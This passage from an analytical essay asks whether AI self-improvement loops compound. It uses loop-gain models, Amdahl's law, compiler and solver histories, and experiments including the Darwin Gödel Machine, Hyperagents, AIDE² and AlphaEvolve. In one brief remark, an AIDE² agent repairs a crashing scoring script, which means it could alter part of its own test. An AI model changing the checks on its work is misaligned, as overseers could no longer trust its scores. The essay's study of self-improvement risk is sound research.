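| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

With *a* = 0.5, R never gets near 1, but the feedback still brings AI to the four-fifths point 22 years sooner. With *a* = 3, R is above 1 only while AI goes from about 11% to 30% of the way to the limit. This supercritical period ends long before the halfway point, but AI keeps the lead it gained. With *a* = 15, AI passes the halfway and four-fifths points within six months of each other, and R falls below 1 only after that.

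A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit, which would lower σ and might push R above 1 again, like refuelling a reactor. Progress could then come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the values of *a* to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has directly measured *a*, how χ changes or how quickly σ rises. The 24-year baseline draws on surveys of experts, and the positions of the halfway and four-fifths points are arbitrary.

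### Several laboratories together

Burtsev's model also covers laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each advance in one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further advance there and, if they share their work, 0.4 in the other. Without sharing, each has an R of 0.7, and the effects of an advance fade. The two become jointly supercritical when they share. If each starts with one advance, each gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1, and then 1.21 in the next round.

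This gives Hanson's point about shared tools a precise form, but it does not support the idea that shared growth must be gradual. Burtsev compares an open group of three developers, each subcritical alone, with three closed laboratories that share little. The open group starts with 20% less research and has a longer delay, but it goes from the halfway point to the four-fifths point in 2.8 years, while the closed laboratories take 6.1 years. Burtsev chose these values for illustration too. The example shows that growth could depend on many parties, as Hanson argued, and still be very fast. It also shows that a government that measured each laboratory separately could find every R below 1 and miss a loop that was growing across all of them.

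## Why gains from software optimisation run out

Engineers who optimise a program usually find that the gains shrink much sooner than in a chain reaction, which can keep nearly the same loop gain for thousands of generations. Part of the program may not get any faster, the computer has a maximum speed, and the easiest improvements tend to come first. New algorithms have often been an exception, making some programs thousands of times as fast, though usually while hardware was also improving and the number of researchers was growing.

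### The part that does not improve

Suppose a program spends 30 minutes on calculations and another 30 minutes reading files from a disk. Engineers keep doubling the speed of the calculations but can't make the disk any faster.

| Speed-up of the calculations | Time on calculations | Time on the disk | Speed-up of the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 min | 30 min | 1 |
| 2 | 15 min | 30 min | 1.33 |
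| 4 | 7.5 min | 30 min | 1.6 |
| 8 | 3.75 min | 30 min | 1.78 |
| Infinite | 0 min | 30 min | 2 |

If a program spends half its running time on calculations, each doubling of their speed saves half as much time as the one before. Even if the calculations took no time, the program would only be twice as fast.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let *p* be the fraction of the running time spent on the part that engineers improve, and let *f* be the speed-up of that part. If the program originally took one unit of time, the rest of it still takes 1 − *p*, and the improved part now takes *p*/*f*. The speed-up of the whole program is therefore

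1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*f*)

As *f* increases, this approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2 when *p* is 0.5 and 10 when *p* is 0.9. The compiler's limiting speed-up, 1/(1 − *s*), has the same form, but *p* is a share of the running time and does not describe a loop.

*CLEAR*, a paper on measuring computer performance, uses the same formula for processors with several cores, which can work on different parts of a job at once. If a program can split 95% of its work among cores, it runs only 9.7 times as fast on 18 cores as on one.

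An engineer who waits 48 minutes of an eight-hour day for a compiler spends a tenth of the day waiting (*p* = 0.1), so even an instant compiler would make the engineer's work only 1.11 times as fast.

Amdahl's law limits how much engineers can gain by speeding up one part of a program. If a program spends half its time on calculations and half reading from a disk, making the calculations eight times as fast cuts their share of the running time to 11%. A disk twice as fast would then help far more than any further work on the calculations. A self-improving system can avoid this limit only by improving every part that takes up much of its time. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to AI development. If a model needs two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI can make only one of them more efficient, progress stalls until AI can improve the other too.

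### The hardware ceiling

A chip can do only so many calculations per second. If a program already uses 50% of that capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on the same chip, unless someone finds a way to do the job with fewer calculations. Cunningham and colleagues give this example for kernels, the small programs that do most of the arithmetic in an AI model.

Most programs are much further from the ceiling than that. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this by multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) with 4,096 rows and columns each. They started with a simple program in Python, which is easy to write but slow to run, and made it about 63,000 times as fast. Hennessy (2020) rounds the speed-ups from the main steps to factors of 50 for rewriting the program in C, 7 for using all 18 cores, 20 for using memory better and 9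 for using instructions that handle several numbers at once.

One of the paper's authors later gave a more detailed breakdown of a similar exercise from a course at MIT. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, lists these steps:

| Change | Running time | Speed-up from this change | Share of the computer's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Python program | 21,042 s | – | less than 0.001% |
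| Rewrite in Java | 2,387 s | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| Rewrite in C | 1,156 s | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Reorder the loops | 178 s | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Turn on the compiler's optimisations | 55 s | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Use all the cores | 3.0 s | 18 | 5.4% |
| Split the matrices into small blocks | 1.3 s | 2.3 | 13% |
| Let the compiler use vector instructions | 0.70 s | 1.9 | 23% |
| Choose the vector instructions by hand | 0.39 s | 1.8 | 42% |

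A job that took nearly six hours now takes less than half a second, a speed-up of about 53,000 times. The program runs at 42% of this computer's peak speed, so it can become at most another 2.4 times as fast on the same machine. Intel's own library for the same job, tuned by specialists, reached 40% of peak in the same test.

The largest gain was the fifth of the eight, when the program began to use all the cores, so the gains did not shrink steadily as the program approached peak speed. An engineer who looked only at the sizes of the earlier gains could not have predicted it, or known how soon the improvements would run out. The share of peak speed already reached is a better guide to how much improvement is left. The compiler's optimisation settings and its vector instructions together contributed only a factor of six, and most of the rest depended on people choosing another language or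 reorganising the work.

A new computer can have a higher peak speed, but old software may not run much faster on it. Schardl also tried a machine with 48 cores and a peak speed more than five times as high. The version with small blocks took 1.09 seconds on it, compared with 1.3 seconds on the old machine, and reached less than 3% of the new peak. Using the compiler's best vector instructions raised that to 3.6%. A version written by hand reached 58%, making it 16 times as fast as the compiler's best version.

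The handwritten version was faster because it moved less data. In a simplified example, the compiler's method takes 208 transfers to and from memory to calculate a row of 16 results. Calculating a four-by-four block instead takes 88, because the processor can use each number several times while it is close by. Schardl then tried a version that halved the number of memory reads again, but it ran more slowly. It had to rearrange numbers inside the processor, and only one unit in each core could do that, so this unit replaced memory as the bottleneck.

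### Ceilings on the method itself

A computer's peak speed limits how many calculations it can do per second, but a better algorithm can reduce the number needed. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Engineers can apply his method repeatedly to larger matrices by splitting each one into four smaller ones. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this cuts the number of multiplications by about 80%, though it also requires extra additions.

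Algorithms can also be improved only so far. The usual method of multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes *n*³ multiplications, and Strassen's takes about *n*^2.81. No method can take fewer than *n*² steps, because the computer has to write down the *n*² numbers in the answer. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) describes the gains of recent decades as fairly modest. Between 1987 and 2024, researchers lowered the exponent from about 2.376 to about 2.372. These later methods save time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses.

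### Proebsting's law

Engineers usually start with the improvements that offer the most for the least work, so the ones that remain are smaller or harder to make. Compilers are a good place to look for this effect because people have worked on them since the 1950s.

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting suggested, partly as a joke, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, or by about 4% a year. Hardware was then improving by about 60% a year. To test his claim, Proebsting proposed compiling a program with and without the compiler's optimisations and comparing the running times. If the optimised version is four times as fast after 36 years of compiler research, that research has doubled the program's speed twice, or once every 18 years.

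Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the test on SPEC95, a standard set of programs. He took the optimised results from the computer's manufacturer, which had a strong incentive to choose the best settings, and measured the unoptimised ones himself.

| Type of program | Average speed-up from optimisation | Range | Yearly gain since 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number work, such as compiling and compressing files | 3.3 | 2.4 to 5.0 | just under 3% |
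| Scientific calculation | 8.1 | 3.5 to 17.3 | just under 5% |

Scott concluded that the law is probably true. The test does underestimate what compilers have achieved, because even with optimisation turned off, the compiler used some techniques for producing good code. Scott thought this mattered little, since most of those techniques were already known by 1965.

A steady gain of 3% a year is slow, but it is exponential growth and would continue without limit. To tell whether improvements are running out, we need to know whether the rate has fallen, and Scott's test gives only the total gain. In a later post with the same title, Kapoulkine (2022) compiled a library for processing 3D models with LLVM versions from 2010 and 2020, and timed the results on the same computer. Proebsting's law predicts that the code would become about 50% faster over that period, but most of it became only 10–20%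 faster, and some became up to 5% slower. Kapoulkine suggested changing the law to one doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing.

This is weaker evidence than Scott's, because Kapoulkine spent just an evening on the test and had already tuned the library carefully by hand, which left less for a compiler to improve. We would expect the slower rate if the best optimisations came first, but the gains might be larger in a test on ordinary code.

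Kapoulkine also found that the newer compiler took 2.2 times as long to compile the library with the usual optimisations. This is a reasonable trade for most users, because they compile a program once and run it many times. If a compiler's main job were to compile itself, though, each round would take longer than before, because code that runs 10–20% faster cannot make up for more than twice as much work.

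### Solvers and chess engines

New algorithms have sped up software much more than compilers have. Some of the clearest evidence comes from solvers, programs that find the best answer to a problem with many constraints, such as scheduling an airline's crews. Robert Bixby, a co-founder of two solver companies, estimated that better algorithms made solvers about 3,300 times as fast between 1988 and 2004 at linear programming, which covers problems whose costs and constraints are all simple sums. Computers became about 1,600 times as fast over the same period, so the combined speed-up was more than five million times.

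Thorsten Koch and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2001 to 2020. They found that algorithms for linear programming had become about nine times as fast, and those for the harder problems where some answers must be whole numbers about 50 times as fast. Better hardware sped up both by another factor of 20.

Gains in linear programming slowed from about 66% a year in the earlier study to about 12% in the later one. The studies used different test problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that new algorithms can also have diminishing returns. Even so, 12% a year is several times the rate Scott found for compilers, and solvers for the harder problems improved by more than 20% a year.

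Katja Grace's 2013 survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades in Elo, the rating system that chess players use. The data were noisy but consistent with better hardware causing about half of the improvement. A chess program usually gets stronger if it can look at more positions before it moves, so a faster computer helps even if the program stays the same.

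Whether the chess record shows diminishing returns depends on the scale. A gain of 50 points every year is linear growth in Elo. But by design, each 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so the odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about a third every year.

### How much cheaper it became to match GPT-2

AI researchers have especially detailed records for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. METR (April 2026) traces this figure to Parker Whitfill's estimate of training time on the same hardware, though people sometimes treat it as a fall in cost.

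| What the estimate measures | Period | Fall | Includes better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time to reach GPT-2's accuracy | 2019–2026 | about 700-fold | No |
| Cost of beating the largest GPT-2 on a set of tests | 2019–January 2026 | about 600-fold, from $43,000 to $73 | Yes |
| Cost of matching the largest GPT-2 | 2019–2024 | about 75-fold, from $50,000 to $672 | Yes |
| Record time in a public competition | May 2024–March 2026 | 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 | No |

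The $73 figure comes from a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). The 75-fold estimate comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), which attributes a factor of about ten to cheaper computing, three to needing fewer calculations, and the remaining factor of a little over two to using more of each chip's capacity. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

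If hardware also accounts for about a factor of ten in Karpathy's figure, software and data account for a factor of only about 60, far less than 700. Neither estimate is very precise, because they use different definitions of GPT-2's level of performance and OpenAI published little about the original training.

According to METR, Whitfill and Gundlach agree more closely on one part of the progress, the fall in the number of calculations needed. Both find that it fell by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7 a year, or between 27 and 41 over seven years. For Whitfill's total to reach a factor of 700, the same chips must also have done about 20 times as many useful calculations per second, for example by using less precise numbers.

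That second source of improvement is limited, and developers seem to have used up much of it. The public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, began with code that was already highly optimised for its chips. Gundlach estimates that better use of the chips contributed a factor of only 1.1 to the competition's roughly 30-fold speed-up. Almost all the rest came from doing fewer calculations.

### How much research the improvements took

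In the speedrun, volunteers race to train a small model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips of a fixed type, so their progress cannot come from better hardware. METR (July 2026) interviewed two of the leading contributors and asked a language model to judge the effort behind each record. From this, it estimated that the improvements took about 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000 at a junior AI researcher's pay.

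At first, each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour. After the first 18 or so records, the cost rose to about $2,500. The early contributors were mostly copying or adapting techniques that other researchers had developed, and METR did not count that earlier work, so the rise is not clear evidence that people made the easy improvements first. METR found that an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one.

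As the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, the cost of each 1% improvement stayed about the same. The contributors told METR that good ideas were getting harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. METR calls its estimates highly uncertain and doubts that the cost would stay level over a wider range. Still, the estimates are evidence that returns can remain steady for at least one doubling of speed in a field where people have already made many improvements.

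The volunteers' 1,650 hours are a small part of the research behind these results. METR classified the records and attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques from elsewhere, 3.0 to adapted techniques and only 1.6 to ideas that contributors invented for the speedrun. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The fall in training time since 2019 therefore depended on a fast-growing research effort, but nobody has measured how much of that effort went into techniques that help with GPT-2.

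Past algorithmic progress may also have depended on hardware growth that made larger models possible. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most important new algorithms save a larger share of the work on larger models. Cunningham and colleagues put the resulting efficiency gains at about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If a company stopped adding computing power, its algorithms might therefore improve more slowly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be due to better training data, and that estimates of the yearly gain could be wrong by close to a factor of ten.

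### Must the returns to intelligence fall?

These records are relevant to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the premise that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that Chalmers and other defenders of an intelligence explosion rely on assumptions about growth that they have not supported. Thorstad's best evidence is the falling productivity of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports the eighteenfold fall for computer chips and the same pattern across a wide range of industries, products and firms.

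Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reviews the debate over this work and finds considerable agreement about the data, but not about what they mean. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that the economy has become worse at turning good ideas into growth. This might explain slow growth across an economy, but it doesn't explain chips well, because progress there is measured by how closely manufacturers can pack the components.

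A stronger reply to Thorstad is that the decline in research productivity may be too slow to prevent an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings while research productivity fell 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. If the researchers ran on their own chips, as in Yudkowsky's model, each doubling would take 1.15/2, or about 57%, as long as the last, and progress would accelerate despite the falling productivity.

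Thorstad's side has a good answer to this in Amdahl's law. Chip research also requires factories, materials and physical tests, which would not run twice as fast just because the researchers did. If thinking takes up half the time, infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the research AI can speed up, not just on the 18-fold figure.

In 2014, the writer Ramez Naam suggested that designing a mind with an intelligence of 2 is probably more than twice as hard as designing one with an intelligence of 1, so each generation of machines would make a smaller improvement than the one before.

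As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that designing a machine of intelligence *J* takes *J*² units of work, and that a machine of intelligence *I* can do 4*I* units before its successor replaces it. If each machine has to design its successor from scratch, the successor's intelligence is √(4*I*). If it can start from its own design, which already represents *I*² units of work, the successor's intelligence is √(*I*² + 4*I*).

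| Generation | Designed from scratch | Built on the previous design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting machine | 1 | 1 |
| 1st | 2 | 2.24 |
| 2nd | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| 3rd | 3.36 | 5.37 |
| 4th | 3.67 | 7.10 |
| Limit | 4 | None |

In the middle column, the gains are 100%, 41%, 19% and 9%, and intelligence levels off at 4, much as the searching compiler levels off when it restarts from the same source code every round. In the last column, the percentage gains also shrink, but each generation adds slightly more points than the one before, and the increase approaches 2 points. Both columns use Naam's premise, but it leads to a ceiling only if the machines cannot keep their predecessors' work.

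The best reply to Naam is that engineers normally keep earlier work. In the speedrun, for example, every record starts from the code of an earlier one. But this reply supports only steady growth, and Chalmers's premise requires more. With these numbers, intelligence would grow exponentially only if a machine twice as intelligent could do four times as much design work. If the difficulty rose exponentially with intelligence, which Naam also considered possible, even machines that kept all earlier work would soon improve only very slowly.

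## Programs that rewrite themselves, round by round

For more than forty years, researchers have built programs that change their own rules or code. For some recent programs, they have measured how much each round gained. The gains usually shrink from round to round, and a 2026 experiment found that they can shrink even while the program is getting better at improving itself.

### EURISKO and the bootstrap fallacy

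Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the 1980s, worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some were about a particular subject, such as designing computer chips. Others suggested new heuristics and could be applied to any heuristic, including themselves. For example, EURISKO went from the rule about extreme cases to one about cases close to the extremes. According to Lenat, most of the thinking behind the program went into finding a way to write heuristics that could usually be changed without breaking.

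EURISKO became the champion at Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships, without having played a human beforehand. But it eventually stopped improving, even though Lenat was helping it remove bad rules. Yudkowsky, who discussed EURISKO alongside the compiler in 2008, argued that each improvement led to too few new ones because EURISKO changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules.

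Unlike a compiler, EURISKO was free to change its own behaviour, including the rules it used to change its rules, but it still stopped improving.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that failures like this led many researchers to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Their main evidence was decades of learning programs that had stalled at a disappointing level, and they most often cited EURISKO and Lenat's earlier program AM. Programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area that someone had chosen in advance, and more general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. There was also a theoretical argument that a program has to make strong assumptions about what it will find in order to learn quickly, and that those assumptions limit what it can learn.

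Hall accepted the evidence about these programs but doubted the general conclusion. Evolution also builds on what it has already found, and each new structure gives it more possibilities to search. By the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, there must be some way to keep the search manageable as things get more complex, and Hall thought software could probably copy it.

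Hall found an argument about science most convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories and eventually die, but there is no obvious limit to what the scientific community can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build one that works like a community of scientists.

These are good reasons to doubt that every self-improving system has a ceiling, but they are weak evidence about speed. Evolution took billions of years, and science has kept up its pace partly by employing more and more scientists. Hall also suggested that the starting level of intelligence might matter. A very fast AI of average human intelligence might just get a lot of work done, while an equally fast one with the intelligence of a top scientist might improve itself faster and faster. In that case, the loop gain could be below 1 for a program like EURISKO and above 1 for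 a much more capable one, so EURISKO's failure would be weak evidence about later systems.

### Language models that edit their own tools

EURISKO's changes were mostly blind, whereas a modern language model can read a program and suggest a sensible change to it. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early attempt to use this ability for repeated self-improvement. The process starts with a simple "improver", a program that takes some code and a measure of how well the code works, then uses a language model to try to write a better version. In each round, the improver tries to improve its own code, and the result becomes the improver for the next round.

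The language model stays the same throughout. The measure scores an improver by how much it improves solutions to other tasks, on the theory that an improver that does this well will probably also be good at improving itself. The improver can read the measure's source code. When the researchers replaced that code with an English description, the system made non-trivial improvements less often.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) went further with a coding agent that can edit all of its own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

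Each round begins with an agent from an archive of earlier versions. The agent studies records of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts 10 programming tasks, and up to 200 if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code. The agent can change its tools and workflow, but the language model, the test and the archive's rules stay fixed. In one run, agents gained the ability to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to try a task several times and pick the best attempt.

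After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20% at the start. The run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours for each new agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in which the original agent made all the changes, and gains in that run tapered off quickly. This suggests that the main run kept improving because the agents were getting better at editing agents as well as at other programming tasks.

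The size of the improvement depended heavily on the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the original, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the same changes to the agent raised the score only from 23% to 33%.

The design relies on the assumption that an agent that programs better is also better at improving itself. But *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), cites later work in which an agent's own score could be a poor guide to how good its descendants would be.

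### Testing whether the improver gets better

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent follows a human-written procedure to look for improvements and cannot change that procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. The model, the tests and the way of choosing which agent to modify next stayed fixed. The new system improved about as much as the old one on programming tasks, and it also worked in other areas, where people would have had to rewrite the old procedure by hand.

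The system made useful changes to its own improver. One version began recording the scores of earlier versions, and another kept notes on what had worked and what had gone wrong. To test whether such changes made it a better improver in general, the researchers froze improvers that had evolved on two jobs, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then gave each one 50 attempts to produce a better program for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. A program's score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

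| Improver | Starting program | Median gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 |
| Original | Evolved on the other jobs | 0.10 |
| Evolved on the other jobs | Original | 0.62 |
| Evolved on the other jobs | Evolved on the other jobs | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the evolved improver. However, the original program scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the 0.62 came from fixing the format.

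A longer experiment was less encouraging. The researchers let the improvers keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds on the grading job. Those that had already evolved on other jobs scored 0.64, and those that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The large head start had almost disappeared, like the effect of a push on a loop whose gain is below 1. Both groups may also have been approaching the best score they could get, which would hide a lasting advantage. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

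Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a more direct test at the company Weco AI. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that does AI research, such as training a model to be more accurate. An outer agent proposes a change to the research agent's code, and the changed version works on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget. The changed version replaces the current one only if it does better on hidden data.

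In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 changes and accepted seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. Two of the accepted changes came in the first six attempts and the other five in the remaining 93, with no clear trend in the gaps between those five. An earlier version beat the last one on two of four outside tests. One of the changes repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed, which was helpful but also means that the agent could change part of the test.

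Throughout this run, the outer agent was the one the company's engineers had built, so the run produced a better research agent but did not show that this agent was better at making improvements. To test that, the researchers put a research agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. They called this an ignition test. Both agents had to improve the same starting version, with three runs of 50 attempts each.

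The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final score after about 20 attempts and the engineers' agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs of each too few to draw a conclusion. They write that more runs would have cost too much. At the pace of the main run, these six would take about 24 days if run one after another.

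### A better improver with smaller gains

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest round-by-round figures. Its system improves a fairly small language model by writing new training data, editing the model's scaffold, or training the model further. A second component chooses the order of these steps and can rewrite the instructions for each. After every round, a third component revises how the second makes those choices. The same language model runs all of these steps and components, with no help from a stronger one. The tests, the rule for accepting a new version and the third component stay fixed.

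The researchers ran five rounds, each with the same budget, and repeated them without the revisions between rounds. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, on four tests of programming, science and mathematics.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 and 4 together | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original improver in every round | 10.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| Improver revised after each round | 10.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 26.2 |

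Each gain was on average about 0.5 times the previous one with the original improver and about 0.6 times with the revised improver. If these ratios held indefinitely, the total gains would approach 10.9/(1 − 0.5), or about 22 points, and 10.9/(1 − 0.6), or about 27 points. Five rounds had therefore already produced about 95% of each total. The ratios are not strictly loop gains, because each round had a new budget and would probably have produced some gain even if the previous round had failed.

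Round 2 is especially informative because both improvers started from the same system. The original improver gained 10.9 points in round 1 but only 4.9 in round 2, or 0.45 times as much, so the system had become harder to improve. The revised improver gained 1.47 times as much as the original in round 2. The combined effect was 0.45 × 1.47 = 0.66, so the gain still shrank by a third from round 1. To keep the gain at 10.9 points, the revised improver would have had to be 2.2 times as effective as the original. Burtsev's model describes the same two opposing effects, better help and harder problems, and here both have been measured for one round.

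The comparison somewhat favors the revised improver. Tan and colleagues kept a separate budget for the revisions, so the 2.3-point advantage does not account for the resources spent on them.

Another possible objection is that test scores cannot go above 100%, so gains have to shrink eventually. Tan and colleagues also ran three rounds on six leading models, changing only their scaffolds. The average score rose from 80.0% to 91.3%, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The ceiling does seem to matter, because the second-round gain was a larger fraction of the first-round gain for the two models with the lowest starting scores. But the share of remaining failures removed also fell, from 37% in the first round to 22% in the second and 12% in the third, so the ceiling does not explain everything. The last failures may also have been the hardest to fix.

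Tan and colleagues compare their system to an amplifier. The system can make better use of the model's existing abilities, but new knowledge has to come from outside, for example from test results, documents or experts. A compiler that optimises itself using records of its own runs has a similar limit.

### Recursive gain

A loop can therefore produce a better product without a better improver, and a better improver without larger gains. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) addresses both problems by defining positive recursive gain, which a system has if it helps to build a successor that is better than it was at making the next improvement. The successor must achieve a larger improvement than the original system could with the same work, or a comparable one with less work. Its own next step must also be easier than the step that produced it, so repeating the old improvement with less work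 isn't enough.

By this standard, the second round of Tan and colleagues' experiment showed no recursive gain, since the same budget produced an improvement of 7.2 points, compared with 10.9 in the first round. That conclusion could change if a point is worth more at a higher score, so anyone applying the definition must first decide what counts as a comparable improvement.

Sunehag also points out that efficiency alone cannot drive such a process forever. Suppose an improvement takes 1,000 steps, and each successor makes an equally large improvement in fewer steps. Each reduction saves at least one step, and no improvement can take less than one, so there can be at most 999 reductions. For recursive gain to continue beyond that, the improvements have to get larger.

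Progress can also speed up without any recursive gain. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 hours of human work and 1,000 hours of computing, and the next takes 500 hours of human work and 3,000 of computing. The total work has risen by three quarters, but if people are the bottleneck and computers are plentiful, the second improvement arrives in half the time.

Other researchers define self-improvement by what a system can change. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a process is recursive only if the system revises the mechanism that makes its updates and then uses the revised mechanism in later rounds. This definition is useful for describing how a system works, but not for predicting whether it will keep improving. Tan and colleagues' system meets the definition in most respects, yet its gains faded, while a much simpler loop that doesn't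 meet it kept improving for many rounds.

### A model that trained on its own answers

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes this simpler loop. The researchers trained a small language model on easy problems in arithmetic, text manipulation and mazes. They then gave it slightly harder problems, trained it on the answers that passed a filter, and repeated the process with harder problems. Although the model's design and training method never changed, it learned to solve problems far harder than those it was first trained on, and its rate of improvement could be exponential. Models that already had general training sped up faster.

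The main danger was what the researchers call an "error avalanche". If a wrong answer gets through the filter, the model learns from it and makes more mistakes in the next round. In effect, the errors have their own loop gain. If 1% of the training answers are wrong and that share grows by half each round, more than half will be wrong after ten rounds. If the share halves each round instead, the errors soon disappear.

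The researchers controlled errors by filtering answers by length and by using majority voting, which keeps the answer that most attempts agree on. If five attempts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help if all the attempts make the same mistake, so it works best when the new problems are only a little harder than the ones the model can already solve. People designed these checks and decided how quickly the problems got harder.

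This probably worked for so long because no step was much harder than the one before. Adding two eleven-digit numbers takes the same method as adding two ten-digit numbers, with one more column. The loop therefore had an almost unlimited supply of new problems just within the model's reach. Neither a fixed test nor a compiler's source code provides such a supply.

Few subjects have both problems like these and an easy way to check the answers. Tan and colleagues surveyed 22 subjects and counted 55 self-improvement loops, with none in eight of the subjects. In 53 loops, the check was an automatic test, a simulation or an attempt to reproduce a known result. Only one, in law, relied on the kind of question that normally needs an expert's judgement.

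### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

The programs described so far mostly improved their own scaffolds or fairly small models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, the company's leading family of models, to write code, and it has also sped up Gemini's training.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of candidate programs for the same problem. A language model changes some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the process repeats. The evaluator, which the user usually supplies, stays the same from round to round. Writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

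Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a kernel used in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by about 1%. At 1.23 times its old speed, the kernel needs 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its old running time, a saving of 18.7%. If that saving is 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken about 1/18.7, or 5.3%, of the original training time. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time would have made training only 1.06 times as fast.

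Cutting the training time by 1% is a speed-up of about 1.01. Suppose that faster training makes the next version of AlphaEvolve better at finding speed-ups in the same proportion. In the simplest compiler model, *s* would then be 0.01, and the limiting speed-up would be

1/(1 − 0.01) = 1.0101…

The first round supplies 1%, and all the later rounds put together would add only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

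This calculation shows how little a 1% gain adds by feeding back into itself. It does not estimate AlphaEvolve's real loop gain, which nobody can work out from the size of one improvement. The real gain might be lower, because finishing a training run slightly sooner does not necessarily make the model better at writing kernels, or higher, because AlphaEvolve could improve many things besides the kernel.

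AlphaEvolve could also keep its old improvements and find new ones elsewhere. If it cut the remaining training time by another 1% in every round, the savings would compound without limit, but halving the training time would take 69 rounds, or more than 34 years at two new models a year.

### An experiment that could show compounding

To show that a loop compounds, researchers could save every version of the improver and of the system it works on, run each improver on each system with the same budget, and compare the gains. This table uses invented numbers to show what a compounding loop would look like.

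| | First system | Second system | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First improver | 10 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Second improver | 18 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Third improver | 32.4 | 19.4 | 11.7 |

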